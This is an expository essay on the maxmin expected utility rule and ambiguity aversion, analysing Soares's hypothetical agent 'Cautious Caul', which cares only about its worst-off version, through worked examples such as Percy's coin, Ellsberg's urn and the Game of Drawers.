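# Agents that care only about their worst-off version: action-dependent utility, self-locating preferences and the reading of maxmin choices

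## What is the worst-case rule, and why did it seem to defy expected utility?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. The standard answer is expected utility theory, under which the agent weights the value of each possible result of an action by its probability and takes the action with the highest total. The maxmin expected utility rule (MMEU, or the maxmin rule) is a more cautious answer for agents that cannot settle on one set of probabilities. Such an agent calculates each action's expected utility under every probability assignment it takes seriously, then picks the action whose lowest expected utility is highest.

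Most writers treat the maxmin rule as a departure from expected utility. In 2014 Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described an agent that makes the maxmin choices for an odd reason. It believes that several worlds exist side by side, each with its own odds and its own version of the agent, and it cares only about the version that its action leaves with the worst odds. We need to state the rule exactly and identify where it departs from expected utility before asking whether this agent is an expected utility maximiser.

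### Expected utility

An agent chooses among actions without knowing which state the world is in. A state settles everything relevant that the agent is unsure of, such as which way a coin fell. Each action yields an outcome in each state, so *Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill 2018), a survey of the field, defines an action simply as a function from states to outcomes.

Two sets of numbers go on top of this. The agent's utility function u gives each outcome a worth, and its credences (degrees of belief, numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1) give each state a probability. Under credences p, the expected utility of an action a is

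E_p[u(a)] = Σ p(s) × u(a(s)), summing over all states s.

Suppose a ticket costs 50¢ and pays $1.10 if a fair coin lands heads. The buyer gains 60¢ on heads and loses 50¢ on tails, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 60¢ − 0.5 × 50¢ = 5¢. If the buyer's utility rises linearly with money, buying is the right choice. That assumption is reasonable for cents but not for fortunes. Someone who takes a sure billion dollars over an even chance of ten billion may well be maximising expected utility, because the later billions add less to a life than the first. Expected utility theory accommodates this kind of risk aversion, which is different from the aversion that motivates the maxmin rule.

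Much of the theory's authority comes from a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he listed axioms for an agent's preferences between actions and proved that an agent that satisfies them all chooses as if it were maximising expected utility under a single probability assignment. An observer infers these probabilities from the agent's choices, chiefly between bets, rather than assuming them at the start. Decision theorists call such an agent a Bayesian. The sure-thing principle, an axiom challenged below, requires that if two actions have the same outcome in some states, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what that common outcome is.

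### Ambiguity and the set of priors

Hill illustrates the difficulty with two urns of black and white balls. The agent has counted the balls in one urn and knows that exactly half are black. It knows only that every ball in the other urn is black or white. Someone who must name a probability for drawing black will probably say "one half" for both urns, but the two answers do not feel like the same state of mind, since the first rests on a count and the second on nothing. John Maynard Keynes used a similar pair of urns in 1921 to argue that evidence has weight as well as direction.

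In the same year, the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable "risk" from unmeasurable "uncertainty", which some authors call Knightian uncertainty but is now more commonly called ambiguity. An agent is under ordinary uncertainty about an event when it has one probability for that event and gambles on it in the usual way. It faces ambiguity when it has a set of probabilities rather than one. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, consider such situations ubiquitous in the real world, so the problem extends beyond urns.

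The set of priors, C, contains every probability assignment that the agent treats as live. For the counted urn, every member of C gives black a probability of 0.5. For the other urn the members might run from 0.3 to 0.7. A Bayesian is the special case in which C has one member. The maxmin rule gives each action the value

V(a) = min over p in C of E_p[u(a)],

and the agent takes the action with the highest V.

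The agent in this formula is pessimistic only across priors. Within each prior, it averages over good and bad luck as any expected utility maximiser does, so it will bet on a coin it knows to be fair if the odds are good enough, even though it may lose. It then judges each act by the lowest of these averages instead of averaging across priors.

How cautious the rule makes the agent depends heavily on which probabilities are in C. An agent that knows nothing about the second urn might let the probability of black range from 0 to 1. Then, as Hill points out, it values a bet on black from that urn below the same bet on an urn with one black ball and ninety-nine white ones. This preference looks extreme. It disappears if the range is 0.4 to 0.6, because the worst-case probability of black is then 0.4, compared with 0.01 for the other urn. But that range is narrower than the agent's information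 strictly warrants, so it is fair to ask where the narrowing came from.

The maxmin rule is not the only way to choose with a set of priors. Under the unanimity rule, which the economist Truman Bewley defended in 1986, an agent prefers one action to another only if it has higher expected utility under every prior in C, so in many cases the agent has no preference. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper, applies both rules to the same set of priors. Choosing f over g is "objectively rational" if f has at least as high an expected utility as g under every prior, and "subjectively rational" if f's minimum expected utility is at least as high as g's. The maxmin rule therefore always ranks the two actions, even when different priors would rank them differently.

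### Sir Percy's coin

Soares worked with a coin, and with a defender of the maxmin rule whom he called Sir Percy. The coin has already landed. Percy knows that somebody may have weighted it, but he doesn't know whether or in which direction, and the most he will say is that his credence in heads lies somewhere in the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. Two bets are on offer:

- Bet 1 costs 50¢ and pays $1.10 if the coin came up heads.
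- Bet 2 costs 50¢ and pays $1.10 if it came up tails.

If p is the probability of heads, bet 1 has an expected gain of 110p − 50 cents and bet 2 an expected gain of 110(1 − p) − 50 cents. Taking utility to be proportional to money, the expected gains are these:

| Choice | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 only | −6¢ | +5¢ | +16¢ | −6¢ |
| Bet 2 only | +16¢ | +5¢ | −6¢ | −6¢ |
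| Both bets | +10¢ | +10¢ | +10¢ | +10¢ |
| Neither | 0¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ |

Percy turns down bet 1 when it is offered alone, because the coin might favour tails, and turns down bet 2 when it is offered alone, because the coin might favour heads. When he is offered both together, he accepts, because he pays a dollar and collects $1.10 whichever way the coin fell, gaining 10¢ for certain.

No Bayesian can justify refusing both bets. Bet 1 is worth taking whenever p is above 5/11 (about 0.455), and bet 2 whenever p is below 6/11 (about 0.545), so at least one is worth taking at any credence. Their expected gains add up to 10¢ whatever p is, so the better bet always has an expected gain of at least 5¢.

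Percy's values do not add up in this way. He values each bet at −6¢, which would sum to −12¢, yet he values the pair at +10¢. This is because the two losses come from different priors. The prior that makes bet 1 look bad (0.4) makes bet 2 look very good, and vice versa. Which prior is worst therefore depends on the action, and no prior gives the pair of bets an expected loss.

Percy does give something up, since a Bayesian with a credence of one half accepts whichever bet is offered and expects to gain 5¢. Percy would answer that if the coin leans the wrong way, the Bayesian has taken on an expected loss of 6¢, while Percy has lost nothing. The unanimity rule is less decisive here. The expected gain from bet 1 ranges from −6¢ to +16¢ depending on the prior, so an agent that requires the same ranking under every prior cannot rank the bet against keeping its money.

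The example is a problem for the Bayesian only if the offers carry no information about the coin. Bookmakers tend to offer bets that they expect to win, so a wary customer who is offered a bet on heads lowers her credence in heads, and when she is offered a bet on tails, she lowers her credence in tails. She can then refuse both bets and still be maximising expected utility.

### Ellsberg's urn

Many real people choose in the same pattern as the fictional Percy. The classic case comes from Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion the chooser doesn't know. Before drawing one ball, she chooses between bets 1a and 1b, then between bets 2a and 2b. Each bet has a prize of $100.

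| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning | Expected prize at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | red | 1/3 | $33.33 |
| 1b | black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| 2a | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33.33 |
| 2b | black or yellow | 2/3 | $66.67 |

Most people prefer 1a to 1b and 2b to 2a, choosing the bet with known odds each time. But the second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize on yellow added to each bet, and by the sure-thing principle, adding the same prize to both bets should not change which one people prefer. Preferring 1a implies that red is more probable than black. Preferring 2b implies that black or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, and therefore that black is more probable than red, so no probability assignment is consistent with both preferences.

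The maxmin rule gives the usual answers, as the last column shows, because it compares the bets by their worst *expected* payoff over a set of priors. A rule that compared only their worst outcomes would treat all four as equally good, since each can pay nothing.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) wrote that many reasonable people neither wish nor tend to conform to Savage's axioms in such cases. He held that their behaviour is deliberate and orderly, although nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from it. Even Savage made choices that his own axioms forbid when he met bets of this kind.

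It is less certain how far the experiments show a dislike of ambiguity itself. Hill reports that later experiments confirmed the preference for known odds but found that it is not universal. When there are ten possible colours instead of two, people tend to prefer the unknown urn. The suspicion that could excuse Percy also affects these experiments, because somebody else usually knows what is in the urn. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference*, removed this difference in information but kept the ambiguity, and the subjects then preferred the ambiguous bet. If that result holds generally, much of what looks like maxmin behaviour in people is a sensible reluctance to bet against someone who knows more. This would not show that Percy's preferences are impossible or unreasonable, which is what matters for the theory.

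### Where the rule came from

Abraham Wald introduced the idea of guarding against the worst case to statistics. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) he treated the statistician as a player in a game against nature, and recommended the procedure with the smallest maximum expected loss. A year later Leonid Hurwicz assumed the agent knows that the true probabilities lie in some set, and scored each action by a weighted average of its best and worst expected payoffs across that set. This becomes the maxmin rule when all the weight is on the worst. Ellsberg later proposed mixing the worst expected payoff with the expected payoff under the agent's best estimate of the probabilities.

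The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin argued for the rule by name in 1982. In their example, Miss Julie is invited to bet on three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first match well and thinks they are exactly equal. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that one player is far better than the other, but not which. A strict Bayesian with no further information gives each player in each match a probability of one half of winning. She expects a close contest in the first match and a rout in the third, but that difference doesn't affect a bet on who wins. Yet Julie might reasonably want to bet only on the first match, and the maxmin rule allows this. An even-money bet of a dollar on that match is worth exactly zero under the only prior she has. If she treats both 0.1 and 0.9 as live probabilities that the player she can back in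 the third match will win (illustrative figures), the same bet there is worth −80¢ at worst.

The rule still lacked a foundation like Savage's. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) circulated their version as a working paper, *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, and published the journal article in 1989. They start from preferences alone. They assume that the agent can compare any two actions, that its comparisons are transitive and continuous, and that it prefers an action that does better in every state. Two further axioms set their version apart, and both concern mixtures.

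A half-and-half mixture of two actions is a single action that gives, in every state, a known 50% chance of each action's outcome in that state. If Percy mixes his two bets this way, he has an even chance of winning 60¢ or losing 50¢ whether the coin lands heads or tails. With utility proportional to money, the mixture is worth 5¢ in both states.

Under expected utility theory's independence axiom, an agent that prefers f to g must also prefer a mixture of f with any third action h to the same mixture of g with h. Percy violates this axiom. He prefers doing nothing (0¢) to bet 1 (−6¢ at worst), but his preference reverses when each is mixed half and half with bet 2. Mixing bet 1 with bet 2 guarantees 5¢, while mixing doing nothing with bet 2 gives half of bet 2, which is worth −3¢ at worst.

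Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only when h is a constant, an action with the same payoff in every state, and call this certainty-independence. The maxmin rule respects it because a sure payoff is worth the same under every prior, so mixing it in cannot change which prior is the worst. If both of Percy's options are mixed half and half with a sure 20¢, their worst-case values are 7¢ and 10¢, and their order stays the same. Adding bet 2 was different because it pays out exactly where bet 1 fails.

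The other axiom, uncertainty aversion, is a preference for hedging. If the agent is indifferent between f and g, then a mixture of them must be at least as good as either one. Percy is indifferent between bet 1 and bet 2, which each lose 6¢ at worst, and much prefers the mixture. In *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors*, Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000) rebuilt the theorem without lotteries at known odds. They describe the axiom as a taste for smoothing utilities across states, because smoother payoffs leave the agent less exposed to doubts about how probable the states are. An expected utility maximiser has no such taste, because if it is indifferent between two actions, it is also indifferent between either one and any mixture of them.

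Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the maxmin formula represents them with some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors. Convex means that if two probability assignments belong to the set, so does every weighted average of them. The set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all actions. An observer can therefore recover a maxmin agent's set of priors from its choices, as with the single prior of Savage's agents.

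The worst-case rule therefore seems to conflict with expected utility theory. Percy's choices fit no credence, and they break independence in a way that a theorem describes precisely. But utility is supposed to be the quantity whose expectation a rational agent maximises. If an agent knowingly turns down the higher expected utility, what it calls utility may be something else, perhaps money or another payoff that is only part of what it cares about.

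The argument about Percy's coin assumes that his credence in heads stays the same from one bet to the other, and that a given gain in a given state is worth the same to him whatever he did to get it. Soares asked whether an agent that violated one of these assumptions could refuse each bet on its own, accept the two together, and still maximise expected utility. His two candidates were Caul, which has a version of itself in every world, and Perry, which believes that nature sets the odds against it after it has acted.

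## How does an agent that cares only about its worst-off version choose?

Percy thinks his coin has one particular weighting and that he cannot find out which. The agent Soares named Cautious Caul thinks the coin has every weighting from 40% to 60% heads, each in a separate world. These worlds are parts of a larger whole, and each contains a version of Caul (Soares calls it a "sliver") considering the same bets. The versions have the same evidence and preferences, so they all act the same way.

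Caul still has ordinary uncertainty within each world-part. In the 40% world-part, the coin has already landed, but the version there does not know how, and the right credence in heads is 0.4. Caul values a bet in that world-part by averaging over heads and tails at those odds. But Caul has no single overall credence in heads, because "heads" names a different event in each world-part. Soares took this to be why no single credence reproduces Caul's choices. A Bayesian who assigned one would leave out some of the structure that Caul believes the world has.

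This belief alone does not make Caul cautious. Suppose another agent also believes in the world-parts but cares equally about all its versions, and for simplicity has only two, at 40% and 60%. Bet 1 loses 6¢ on average for one version and gains 16¢ for the other, so it gains 5¢ on average across the two, and the agent accepts. It behaves like a standard maximiser with a credence of one half. Caul refuses the same bet because it cares only about the version with the worst odds *given the action it takes*. Until Caul has picked an action, no version is the worst off, and different actions can make different versions the worst off.

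In *Knightian uncertainty*, the last post of his series, Soares gave a milder example than Caul's of caring about existing worlds other than in proportion to their size, which may seem odd. He imagined someone who believes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of the world. This person thinks it extremely valuable that humanity survives in some branch, however small, and so might work very hard to bring such a branch into existence, but much less hard to make a large one slightly larger. Soares did not think this preference was necessarily crazy. Caul's preference goes much further, since it ignores all the world-parts but one.

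### The coin, step by step

Recall that bet 1 pays out on heads and bet 2 on tails.

If Caul takes bet 1, its worst-off version is the one in the 40% world-part, where heads is least likely, and that version's expected gain is −6¢. If Caul declines, every version gets 0¢, so it declines. The version in the 60% world-part would have gained 16¢ on average, but Caul doesn't count this in the bet's favour.

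If Caul takes bet 2 instead, the 60% world-part has the worst odds, since tails is least likely there, and the expected gain in it is again −6¢. Caul therefore declines this bet too. The version that had the worst prospects under bet 1 would gain 16¢ on average from bet 2, but Caul ignores that gain because a different version is worst off under bet 2.

If Caul takes both bets, the gain is 10¢ in every world-part, so it makes no difference which version counts, and Caul accepts.

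The value of bet 2 therefore depends on what Caul already holds. If Caul holds no bets, adding bet 2 lowers the value of its position from 0¢ to −6¢. If somebody has already made Caul take bet 1, adding bet 2 raises the value from −6¢ to +10¢. Soares compared this to two potions that each make you sick if you drink them alone but give you superpowers if you drink both. You could sensibly refuse each potion on its own and pay for the pair, because you care about the result of drinking them, and the effect of both isn't the sum of their separate effects. In Caul's case, bet 1 leaves the version in the 40% world-part worse off, and bet 2 more than makes up that version's loss.

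### Ellsberg's urn

Beside its thirty red balls, Ellsberg's urn may hold any number of black ones from 0 to 60, with yellow making up the rest, so 61 different urns are possible. Caul believes that all 61 exist and that a version of itself stands in front of each. These are the expected prizes for three of the versions, those whose sixty balls are all yellow, half and half, or all black:

| Bet | Wins on | 60 yellow | 30 black, 30 yellow | 60 black | Version that counts |
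|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | red | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 | any (all equal) |
| 1b | black | $0 | $33.33 | $66.67 | the one facing 60 yellow |
| 2a | red or yellow | $100 | $66.67 | $33.33 | the one facing 60 black |
| 2b | black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 | $66.67 | any (all equal) |

Like most people, Caul prefers 1a to 1b and 2b to 2a. It rejects 1b because under 1b it cares only about the version that cannot win. It rejects 2a because under 2a it cares only about the version whose urn has no yellow balls, which has a one in three chance of winning.

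This pair of choices violates the sure-thing principle, under which turning 1a and 1b into 2a and 2b by adding the same prize on yellow should not change Caul's preference. But the prize has an expected value of $66.67 for the version facing sixty yellow balls and nothing for the version facing sixty black balls. Adding it to bet 1b mainly helps the versions with few or no black balls, which were the worst off, so the value of the bet rises from $0 to $66.67. Adding it to bet 1a mainly helps the versions with many yellow balls, which were no worse off than the others. The version with no yellow balls gains nothing and is now the worst off, so the value of the bet stays at $33.33.

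Ellsberg's second example, which Machina and Siniscalchi also describe, uses two urns like Hill's, one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion and one with fifty of each. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn from the chosen urn has the chosen colour. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer the urn with the known proportion. Caul has the same preferences. It values a bet on either colour from the unknown urn at $0, because one version's urn is all black and another's is all red. A bet on either colour from the known urn is worth $50 in every world-part. If Caul could hold both the red and the black ticket on the unknown urn, it would value the pair at $100, the same as both tickets on the known urn.

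### Inner payoff and overall utility

The money in these examples is an inner payoff, which a version receives in its own world-part. Caul as a whole maximises overall utility. On Soares's account, Caul maximises both its minimum expected dollars and its expected utility. It appears to give up expected utility only if the dollars are mistaken for utility.

Caul will make one version much worse off to help its worst-off version slightly. Bet 1 loses 6¢ in the 40% world-part and gains 16¢ in the 60% one. If Caul must choose between bet 1 and an action that costs 5¢ in both world-parts, it prefers the sure 5¢ loss, although this takes 21¢ from one version to save the other 1¢. Soares wrote that every version would trade away unlimited amounts of its own expected money to help the worst-off one. This is true only until the version making the sacrifice becomes the worst off itself, after which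 any further sacrifice makes the action worse in Caul's eyes. For example, an action that costs 5¢ in the 40% world-part and 7¢ in the 60% one would be worse for Caul than bet 1.

A more familiar reason to distinguish money from utility is that extra money has diminishing value. Soares showed in *Knightian uncertainty* that this alone can produce Percy's pattern of choices, without an interval of credences or world-parts. If each bet cost $1,000,000 and paid $2,000,001, Soares would refuse either one on its own, because losing $1,000,000 would hurt him more than gaining $1,000,001 would help him. He would accept the two together, because the pair guarantees a profit of $1.

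Caul's refusals differ from ordinary risk aversion because they don't weaken as the stakes shrink. Someone whose utility flattens gradually as wealth increases has almost no reason to turn down a favourable bet for cents, and even less reason at a tenth of the size. Caul still refuses bet 1 at a tenth of the stakes, because it is worth −0.6¢ in the 40% world-part. Caul could also have ordinary risk aversion. The inner payoff would then be the utility of the money to the version that receives it, and the rest of the account would stay the same.

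Bradley (2015) draws a related distinction between a good and a chance of getting it. Under standard expected utility theory, a 2/3 chance at a prize is worth exactly twice as much as a 1/3 chance. Bradley argues that chances may instead have diminishing marginal utility, like money, so that the second third adds less than the first. In Ellsberg's case, suppose that the value of a chance is its square root (a curve chosen only for illustration), and that the agent gives a credence of one half each to the urn with sixty yellow balls and the urn with sixty black ones. Bet 1a gives a chance of 1/3 in both cases, worth 0.58. Bet 1b gives a chance of either 0 or 2/3, worth 0.41 on average. Bet 2a is worth 0.79 and 2b is worth 0.82. The agent therefore makes the usual choices, 1a and 2b, and Bradley holds that these preferences are fully compatible with Bayesian decision theory.

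For both this agent and Caul, utility depends on what happens inside each possible world. On the square-root curve, a chance of 1/3 is worth 0.58 wherever it occurs and whichever bet produced it. Caul has no such fixed scale, so it may care greatly about a version's prospects under one action and give the same prospects no weight under another.

### A utility function for Caul

Soares described Caul's preferences in words. A utility function that represents those preferences is easy to write down when the number of world-parts is finite.

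Number the world-parts i = 1, 2, …, n, and give each a weight m(i) greater than zero, with the weights adding up to 1. The weight is the share that a world-part has in the whole, and it takes the place that a probability has in an ordinary expected utility calculation. Write E_i(a) for the expected inner payoff of action a in world-part i. Let i*(a) be the world-part where E_i(a) is lowest, or the first of them if several are equally low. Then set

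U(a, i) = E_i(a) / m(i) if i = i*(a), and U(a, i) = 0 for every other i.

To find the overall value of an action, multiply the utility in each world-part by its weight and add the results. All the terms but one are zero, and in the remaining term the weight cancels:

Σ m(i) × U(a, i) = m(i*(a)) × E_i*(a)(a) / m(i*(a)) = min over i of E_i(a).

The right-hand side is the value the maxmin rule gives the action. So if the odds in the world-parts match the set of priors, an agent that maximises the weighted sum of U makes the same choices as one that follows the maxmin rule.

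Here is the coin with two world-parts that have a weight of one half each:

| Action | Inner payoff at 40% | Inner payoff at 60% | U at 40% | U at 60% | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −6¢ | +16¢ | −12 | 0 | −6 |
| Bet 2 | +16¢ | −6¢ | 0 | −12 | −6 |
| Both | +10¢ | +10¢ | +20 | 0 | +10 |
| Neither | 0¢ | 0¢ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For bet 1, the utilities of −12 and 0 average to −6, and the same calculation gives the correct values in the other rows. In the row for both bets, the two world-parts tie, and the tie-breaking convention selects the first. Selecting the second would swap the 20 and the 0 without changing the sum.

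U is an action-dependent utility function, which means that the same payoff in the same world-part can have different utilities under different actions. For example, sweetening bet 2 with a gift of 22¢ raises its inner payoffs to 38¢ in the 40% world-part and 16¢ in the 60% one. The version in the 60% world-part now expects 16¢, the same as from bet 1. That 16¢ has a utility of 32 under the sweetened bet 2, where this version is the worst-off, but zero under bet 1, where it is the better-off. The version's own prospects, at least in money, don't explain the difference. Whether an agent with such a utility function still counts as an expected utility maximiser is disputed.

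Without dividing by the weight, the formula would not give the maxmin ranking. Suppose the first world-part has a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1. One action pays 5¢ at worst, in the first world-part, and another pays 10¢ at worst, in the second. The maxmin rule ranks the second action higher. If the utility of the worst-off version were its inner payoff, the weighted sums would be 4.5 for the first action and 1 for the second, and Caul would choose the first. Dividing by the weights makes the sums 5 and 10.

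The weights therefore have no effect on what Caul does, provided they are all positive, as the sum requires. A world-part that makes up a thousandth of the whole counts as much as one that makes up half of it. If the 40% world-part had a weight of 0.001, the utility of bet 1 there would be −6,000, and its contribution to the sum would still be −6.

### When there are infinitely many world-parts

Soares had Caul believe in a continuous range of worlds, one for every weighting between 40% and 60%. The formula does not carry over directly to this range. If the weight is spread evenly, any single point has zero weight, including the worst-off version's world-part, so E_i(a)/m(i) divides by zero. Giving that version a large finite utility wouldn't help, because a single point contributes nothing to an average over the whole range, so every action would have a value of zero.

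For bets on a single event, a Caul that believes only in the 40% and 60% world-parts makes the same choices as one that also believes in all those between. The expected gain from bet 1 is 110p − 50 cents, which is a straight line when plotted against p, and a straight line over an interval always has its lowest point at one of the ends. (If the line is level, as it is for both bets together, every point is equally low.) When there are more than two possible results, the set of priors is a region instead of an interval, and if it has finitely many corners, one world-part for each corner is enough.

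The restriction to a single event is necessary. Suppose someone will toss Percy's coin twice, and a bet costing 51¢ pays $1 if the two tosses match. The chance of a match is p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.52 at both ends of the interval but 0.50 in the middle, because a fair coin is the least likely to land the same way twice. A Caul with just the two extreme world-parts would expect to gain 1¢ in each and would take the bet. A Caul that also believed in a world-part with a fair coin would refuse, because it would care about the version there, which expects to lose 1¢.

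With a continuous range, an agent can also get arbitrarily close to the maxmin value. It counts only a narrow band of world-parts next to the worst one, divides their inner payoffs by the weight of the band, and gives the rest a utility of zero. For bet 1, with the weight spread evenly, a band from 40% to 41% gives a value of −5.45¢, and a band from 40% to 40.1% gives −5.945¢. The value approaches −6¢ as the band narrows but never reaches it, so this agent cares about a small group of badly placed versions and is only approximately Caul.

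### Worst odds and worst outcomes

Like the maxmin rule, Caul guards against the odds being bad, but not against an unlucky outcome. Soares illustrated the difference with a tennis match between Anabel and Zara, like the third of Miss Julie's. One of them would win 99 matches out of 100 against the other, but Caul has no idea which. It therefore believes in two world-parts, one where Anabel is the stronger player and one where Zara is.

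A bookmaker offers odds of 2:1 on whichever player Caul likes. For a stake of $1, Caul wins $2 if its player wins the match. A standard maximiser with a credence of one half in each player expects to gain 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = 50¢ and gladly accepts. If Caul backs Anabel, it cares about the version in the world-part where Anabel is weaker. That version expects 0.01 × $2 − 0.99 × $1 = −97¢. If Caul backs Zara, it cares about the version in the other world-part, which also expects to lose 97¢. Being free to choose the player doesn't help, because the version that counts changes along with the choice. (If the bookmaker let Caul back both players at these odds, it would do so at once, since one bet would win $2 and the other would lose $1.)

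If the bookmaker raises the odds to 100:1, the worst-placed version still loses its dollar 99 times out of 100, but it wins $100 the other time, so its expected gain is 0.01 × $100 − 0.99 × $1 = 1¢. Caul accepts, and would accept any odds above 99:1.

An agent that cared about the worst *outcome* would also refuse the bet at 100:1, or at any other odds, because it might back the stronger player and still see her lose. Soares described this agent as a Caul for which all uncertainty is ambiguity. With no ordinary odds to weigh, it maximises the lowest payoff that could actually occur. He thought this wildly impractical. He argued in *Knightian uncertainty* that the true worst case in any reasonably complicated situation is something like the laws of physics turning out to be a trick and everybody suffering for ever, which nobody can plan around.

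Caul ends up in the same position when the outcome is certain within each of its world-parts. In Soares's example, the match is over, and a friend whom Caul trusts completely has given it a complicated logical sentence that is true if and only if Anabel won. Caul hasn't yet worked out whether the sentence is true, but it knows that the right credence is either 0 or 1. If it treats this as ambiguity, it believes in one world-part where Anabel has certainly won and another where she has certainly lost. Whichever player Caul bets on, its worst-off version is certain to lose, so it refuses to bet even when offered odds of a billion to one.

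The change from 100:1 to a billion to one comes from a difference in the weaker player's chance in the world-part that counts, not from how confused Caul is about the players. In both cases, Caul cannot say who is better or who won. If the weaker player's chance is ε, Caul needs odds of more than (1 − ε)/ε to 1, which is 99:1 when ε is 0.01 and 999:1 when ε is 0.001. When ε is zero, no odds are long enough. Caul's choices therefore depend heavily on where it draws the line between ambiguity and ordinary uncertainty, and Soares did not specify how.

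On the ordinary side of that line, Caul can be surprisingly bold. Soares's Game of Drawers has two boxes, and Caul faces one of them without knowing which. Each box has a drawer A and a drawer B, and Caul has to pick a letter. In either box, drawer A holds a gamble that loses $1,000 with a probability of 99%. The other 1% of the time it pays $99,300 in box 1 and $99,500 in box 2. Drawer B holds a sure $2 in box 1 and a sure $10 in box 2. The expected gains are small by comparison:

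| Drawer | Box 1 | Box 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +$3 | +$5 | +$3 |
| B | +$2 | +$10 | +$2 |

Soares expected most people to take drawer B. Caul, which treats the identity of the box as ambiguous and the gambles as fair, takes drawer A and loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. Box 1 is the worse box to face whichever drawer Caul opens, so the version facing box 1 is the worst-off under both actions, and Caul takes the drawer that is best on average for that version. A standard maximiser would take drawer A only if its credence that it was facing box 1 were above 5/6. At a credence of one half, it expects $4 from drawer A and $6 from drawer B, so it takes the safe money in drawer B.

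The table below compares Caul's choices with those of a standard maximiser that is risk-neutral in money and assigns credence one half to each of the two possibilities in question (heads or tails, either player, either box). For Ellsberg's urn, it considers black and yellow equally likely. The figures in brackets are worst-case expected payoffs for Caul and expected payoffs for the standard maximiser.

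| Case | Caul | Standard maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Coin, bet 1 or bet 2 alone | refuses (−6¢) | accepts (+5¢) |
| Coin, both bets together | accepts (+10¢) | accepts (+10¢) |
| Urn, 1a or 1b | 1a ($33.33 against $0) | indifferent ($33.33 each) |
| Urn, 2a or 2b | 2b ($66.67 against $33.33) | indifferent ($66.67 each) |
| Tennis, $1 at 2:1 on either player | refuses (−97¢) | accepts (+50¢) |
| Tennis, $1 at 100:1 on either player | accepts (+1¢) | accepts (+$49.50) |
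| Finished match, $1 at a billion to one | refuses (−$1) | accepts (about +$500 million) |
| Game of Drawers | drawer A ($3 against $2) | drawer B ($6 against $4) |

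## Is this agent really an expected utility maximiser?

Soares held that Caul is an expected utility maximiser. He argued that it reasons like any other Bayesian, and that only its picture of the world and its preferences are unusual. He cited the two potions as part of his case, because utility attaches to outcomes and drinking both potions produces an outcome that neither produces alone.

So refusing two bets singly and taking them together doesn't by itself show that an agent isn't an expected utility maximiser. But the potion example doesn't show that Caul is one either. The potions lead to different outcomes, whereas Percy's bets lead to sums of money, and the pair pays the total of what each bet pays. If Caul is like the drinker, its outcomes must differ in some way beyond the money. The independence axiom gives a test that doesn't depend on adding bets together.

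### A fair coin that picks the bet

Suppose somebody offers Caul a package in which a fair coin decides whether it gets bet 1 or bet 2, and that this coin, like the weighted coin, is tossed separately in every world-part. Each version of Caul then has an even chance of getting the bet worth −6¢ to it or the bet worth +16¢, so it expects 5¢, the same amount that the half-and-half mixture was worth to Percy.

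Caul therefore accepts the package, although it refuses each bet when offered alone. If Caul had to take one of the bets, it would pay up to 11¢ to have the coin toss determine which one, instead of taking a named bet. The coin needn't be fair for Caul to accept the package. If bet 1 is selected with probability q, the worst-off version's expected payoff is the smaller of 16 − 22q and 22q − 6 cents, which is positive whenever q is between 3/11 and 8/11 (about 0.27 and 0.73).

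No expected utility maximiser with a utility for each outcome can strictly prefer the package to both bets. The package gives every outcome a probability halfway between its probabilities under the two bets, so

EU(package) = ½ EU(bet 1) + ½ EU(bet 2) ≤ the larger of EU(bet 1) and EU(bet 2).

This proof assumes nothing about the agent's credence in heads or how its utility rises with money. It also holds if the outcomes are spread over many world-parts, so belief in world-parts doesn't cause the trouble. For example, the agent that cares equally about its two versions values the package at 5¢, the same as each bet. The proof does assume that winning 60¢ after the fair coin has picked bet 1 is worth as much as winning 60¢ after simply choosing bet 1, and Caul can be an expected utility maximiser only if that assumption is false.

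### One coin for the whole collection

The result changes if a single toss of the fair coin settles which whole collection of world-parts exists. On heads, every version holds bet 1, and on tails, every version holds bet 2. Caul is now uncertain which collection exists, and a Bayesian averages over the possible collections. The worst-off version expects −6¢ in either collection, so the average of the minima is −6¢ and Caul refuses the package. Independence holds for this coin because the package is worth exactly the average of its components.

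But an agent that values the package at −6¢ no longer follows the maxmin rule, under which the package is worth 5¢ because that is its expected gain under every prior once the fair coin is included.

| Where the fair coin is | What the agent does first | Value of the package | Independence for this coin | Maxmin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A toss inside every world-part | averages over the toss for each version | +5¢ | fails | holds |
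| One toss for the whole collection | finds the worst-off version under each result | −6¢ | holds | fails |

Economists draw the same distinction. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, distinguish a coin tossed after the state of the world is fixed from one tossed before. The later toss is a hedge because it evens out the payoffs across states, while the earlier toss leaves the person holding an ambiguous bet however it lands. In their example, someone who knows little about the weather in either Athens or Beijing can bet $100 on a temperature of at least 20°C in one of them. If a coin picks the city beforehand, this person has two unfamiliar temperatures to worry about instead of one and gains no hedge. In their model, such a lottery can be worth less than the average of the two bets. An agent might thus value a mixture above, at or below the average of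 its components, and only valuing it at the average fits expected utility.

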